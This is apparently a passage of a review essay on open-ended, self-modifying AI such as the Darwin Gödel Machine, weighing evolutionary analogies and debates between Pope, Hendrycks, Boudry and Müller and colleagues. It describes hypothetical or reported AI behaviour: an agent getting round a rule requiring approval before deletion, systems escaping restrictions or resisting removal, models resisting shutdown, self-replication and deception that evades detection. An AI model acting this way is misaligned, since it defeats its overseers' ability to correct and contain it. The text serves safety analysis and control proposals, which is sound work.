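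Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether anyone can control the creativity of an open-ended search both productively and predictably. The two aims conflict because a rule that forbids every temporary drop in performance also rules out stepping stones such as version C in the table of coding agents.

Sheth and colleagues add that guidance may stop working as the system changes. For instance, an instruction to ask before using the delete command no longer protects files once the agent has written a cleanup tool that removes them another way. Developers would have to keep revising their constraints as the agent changes. Hughes and colleagues likewise expect the safety risks of open-ended systems to go beyond those of foundation models. They think the solutions may depend on how each system works, so they want researchers to develop safety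 and open-endedness together.

These are arguments about what could go wrong, and none of the three papers measures how often it does in modern agents. The Statistical Gödel Machine weakens the objection about improvers that change, because its error limit holds however the candidates are produced. But the limit covers only the declared score, so the objection still applies to anything the test doesn't measure.

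How people use the system therefore matters more than whether its search is evolutionary. If developers stop the Darwin Gödel Machine, freeze its best agent and test that agent thoroughly, they are in much the same position as with a trained model. If they let the agent keep editing itself while in use, they have no final version to test, so they need to either check every change or limit what changes can do. It seems fair to call the gap between this second use and training "a difference of kind".

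### How far the word "evolution" fits

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three minimal conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents meet all three. An ordinary training run does not, because it has only one network at a time.

But the agents also do things that organisms can't. A language model reads an agent's code and writes down a reason for its proposed edit, whereas a bacterium doesn't read its own genome and decide which gene to alter. A hyperagent can also save a conclusion about what went wrong and pass it to its descendants. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals hand down traits they acquire during their lives. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a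 new phase of evolution* describes a third mechanism, in which agents could take useful modules from unrelated programs, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species.

Each of these could make AI evolve much faster than life did. But a change made for a reason isn't necessarily well aimed, as He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs suggests.

The biological comparison is therefore a poor guide to speed. It is more useful for thinking about selection, which acts on both planned and random changes.

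### Pope's objection to arguing from evolution

People also disagree about what human evolution implies about AI training. Some people who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI capabilities, argue that a similar leap has happened once before. Evolution slowly built human brains, which then learned so much faster than evolution that civilisation appeared almost at once on an evolutionary timescale. By analogy, training might produce something inside a model that learns much faster than training itself.

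Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy between human evolution and AI training because he argues that the human leap had a cause that training lacks. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and natural selection changes the next generation only slightly. Human culture removed much of this bottleneck by letting people pass on what they had learned. Training never had the bottleneck, since each update changes the weights directly and later updates build on it, so AI has no similar leap to gain from removing it.

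*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this conclusion reaches too far. If we rejected a past event as evidence whenever we understood its mechanism and that mechanism didn't apply directly to AI, we would have to reject most arguments from comparable cases too. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's historical account of lost learning misleading, since some animals do learn from one another. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to use tools by watching older ones.

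Pope's point is still a good reason not to infer a leap from the human case alone. But the reply is right that the comparison can suggest what to look for, such as wasted learning.

An agent built on a frozen model does waste learning in this way. When a task ends, it loses what it worked out unless it has saved a note or changed its code. Self-modification prevents some of this loss, so the comparison with culture fits these agents better than ordinary training. The gains so far look like useful improvements rather than a leap.

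### Hendrycks: selection by competition

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied natural selection to whole AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry summarises Hendrycks as claiming that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. Companies copy and develop the systems that do well and abandon the others.

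Suppose two firms use purchasing agents, but only one firm's agent asks a manager to approve each order. The other firm is faster and wins customers, so its rivals switch to similar agents. Human oversight declines across the industry, though no firm set out to reduce it. If enough competition works like this, selection could favour systems that gain resources and escape restrictions, even when every buyer would have preferred a safer market.

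Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection doesn't automatically produce selfishness. Farmers bred wild animals into docile ones, and companies, customers and regulators likewise put pressure on AI systems to be obedient and helpful. Boudry and Friederich do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion, that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

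The domestication argument is incomplete because breeders can select only for traits they notice. Boudry points out that AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive, which puts deception at a disadvantage. But this works only for deception the companies detect. Ofria used a test to eliminate fast-replicating digital organisms, and the descendants of those it missed took over the population.

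In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes a different objection from Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". This is a fair description of a training run, but it fits the Darwin Gödel Machine less well, because whole agents there have more or fewer children depending on their results. Even there, an agent gains nothing by resisting shutdown, since its score depends only on programming tasks.

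*Instrumental succession* (2026) doubts that current models have a drive to survive. It attributes apparent self-preservation to imitation of human behaviour in the training data, and finds no clear mechanism by which a real disposition would emerge. If that is correct, reports of models resisting shutdown are weak evidence for Hendrycks's argument. But an imitated behaviour could still spread if the agents that had it left more copies of themselves, because selection doesn't depend on where a behaviour came from.

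### Evolvable AI: breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. They distinguish two settings in which AI systems could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which versions reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the standard, and the versions that spread are those best at copying themselves, obtaining resources or avoiding removal. Tierra is a small, enclosed example of an ecosystem scenario.

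Müller and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as one of the systems moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because its designers chose the benchmarks and none of its agents reproduced on their own. He is right about this experiment, but Müller and colleagues have a better case when they look beyond a single laboratory. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and websites may then favour the versions that hold users' attention or get past filters. Boudry compares this to thousands of farmers breeding different dogs, which is still selection by people. The comparison holds as long as each person copying a model can decide which versions to stop copying.

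They also disagree about what selecting for intelligence does. Breeding cattle for milk doesn't help them escape, but selecting AI systems for cognitive ability may erode the advantage that lets people control them. Boudry answers that chess programs became far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. That is good evidence that skill alone doesn't create a wish to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, while the agents in the Hugging Face incident could run code, so their skill mattered for containment. OpenAI concluded that sandboxes alone were not enough for highly capable models.

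Müller and colleagues' most distinctive warning is that trying to remove AIs that already reproduce without supervision can select for the ones that are hardest to remove. Suppose there are a million ordinary copies and ten of a rare type. In each round, defenders delete 90% of the ordinary copies and 50% of the rare ones, and each survivor then makes two more copies. After ten rounds, about six ordinary copies remain, along with about 577 rare ones, whose number grows by half each round. The defenders have reduced the population by over 99.9%, but almost all the remaining copies are hard to remove. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

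Boudry accepts this mechanism and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects an arms race rather than extinction, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and decades of computer viruses haven't caused a comparable catastrophe. These precedents are more reassuring about the most likely outcome than about rare ones, since neither parasites nor computer viruses could plan.

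Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding can fail, because people will have to judge complex systems by their "phenotype", meaning their behavior rather than their inner workings. Rare failures are then easy to miss. If an agent does something catastrophic once in 10,000 tasks, a test on 200 tasks has a 98% chance of missing it, and testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Boudry responds that farmers bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a farmer's mistake affected a few animals at first, whereas a company can put the same faulty agent on millions of computers in a day.

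The reply addresses how close the danger is by citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, either without being explicitly told to or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. To evolve, a copied program also needs variation that its descendants inherit, and enough computing power to keep running without help from people.

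Rana and Singh propose a way for an auditor to distinguish a breeder from an ecosystem. The auditor would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its changes persist in later versions, whether it has ways to vary, whether something selects among the variants, and how much access it has to the outside world. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has persistence, variation and selection, but an outside program creates its agents, and they run in a sandbox with limited network access. A personal assistant that edits its own tools and memory may have much wider access, for example to email and financial records, without being able to copy itself. Rana and Singh propose limits that would keep a system from combining self-copying with broad outside access, including bans on unsupervised self-deployment and on agents that can acquire cloud computing on their own.
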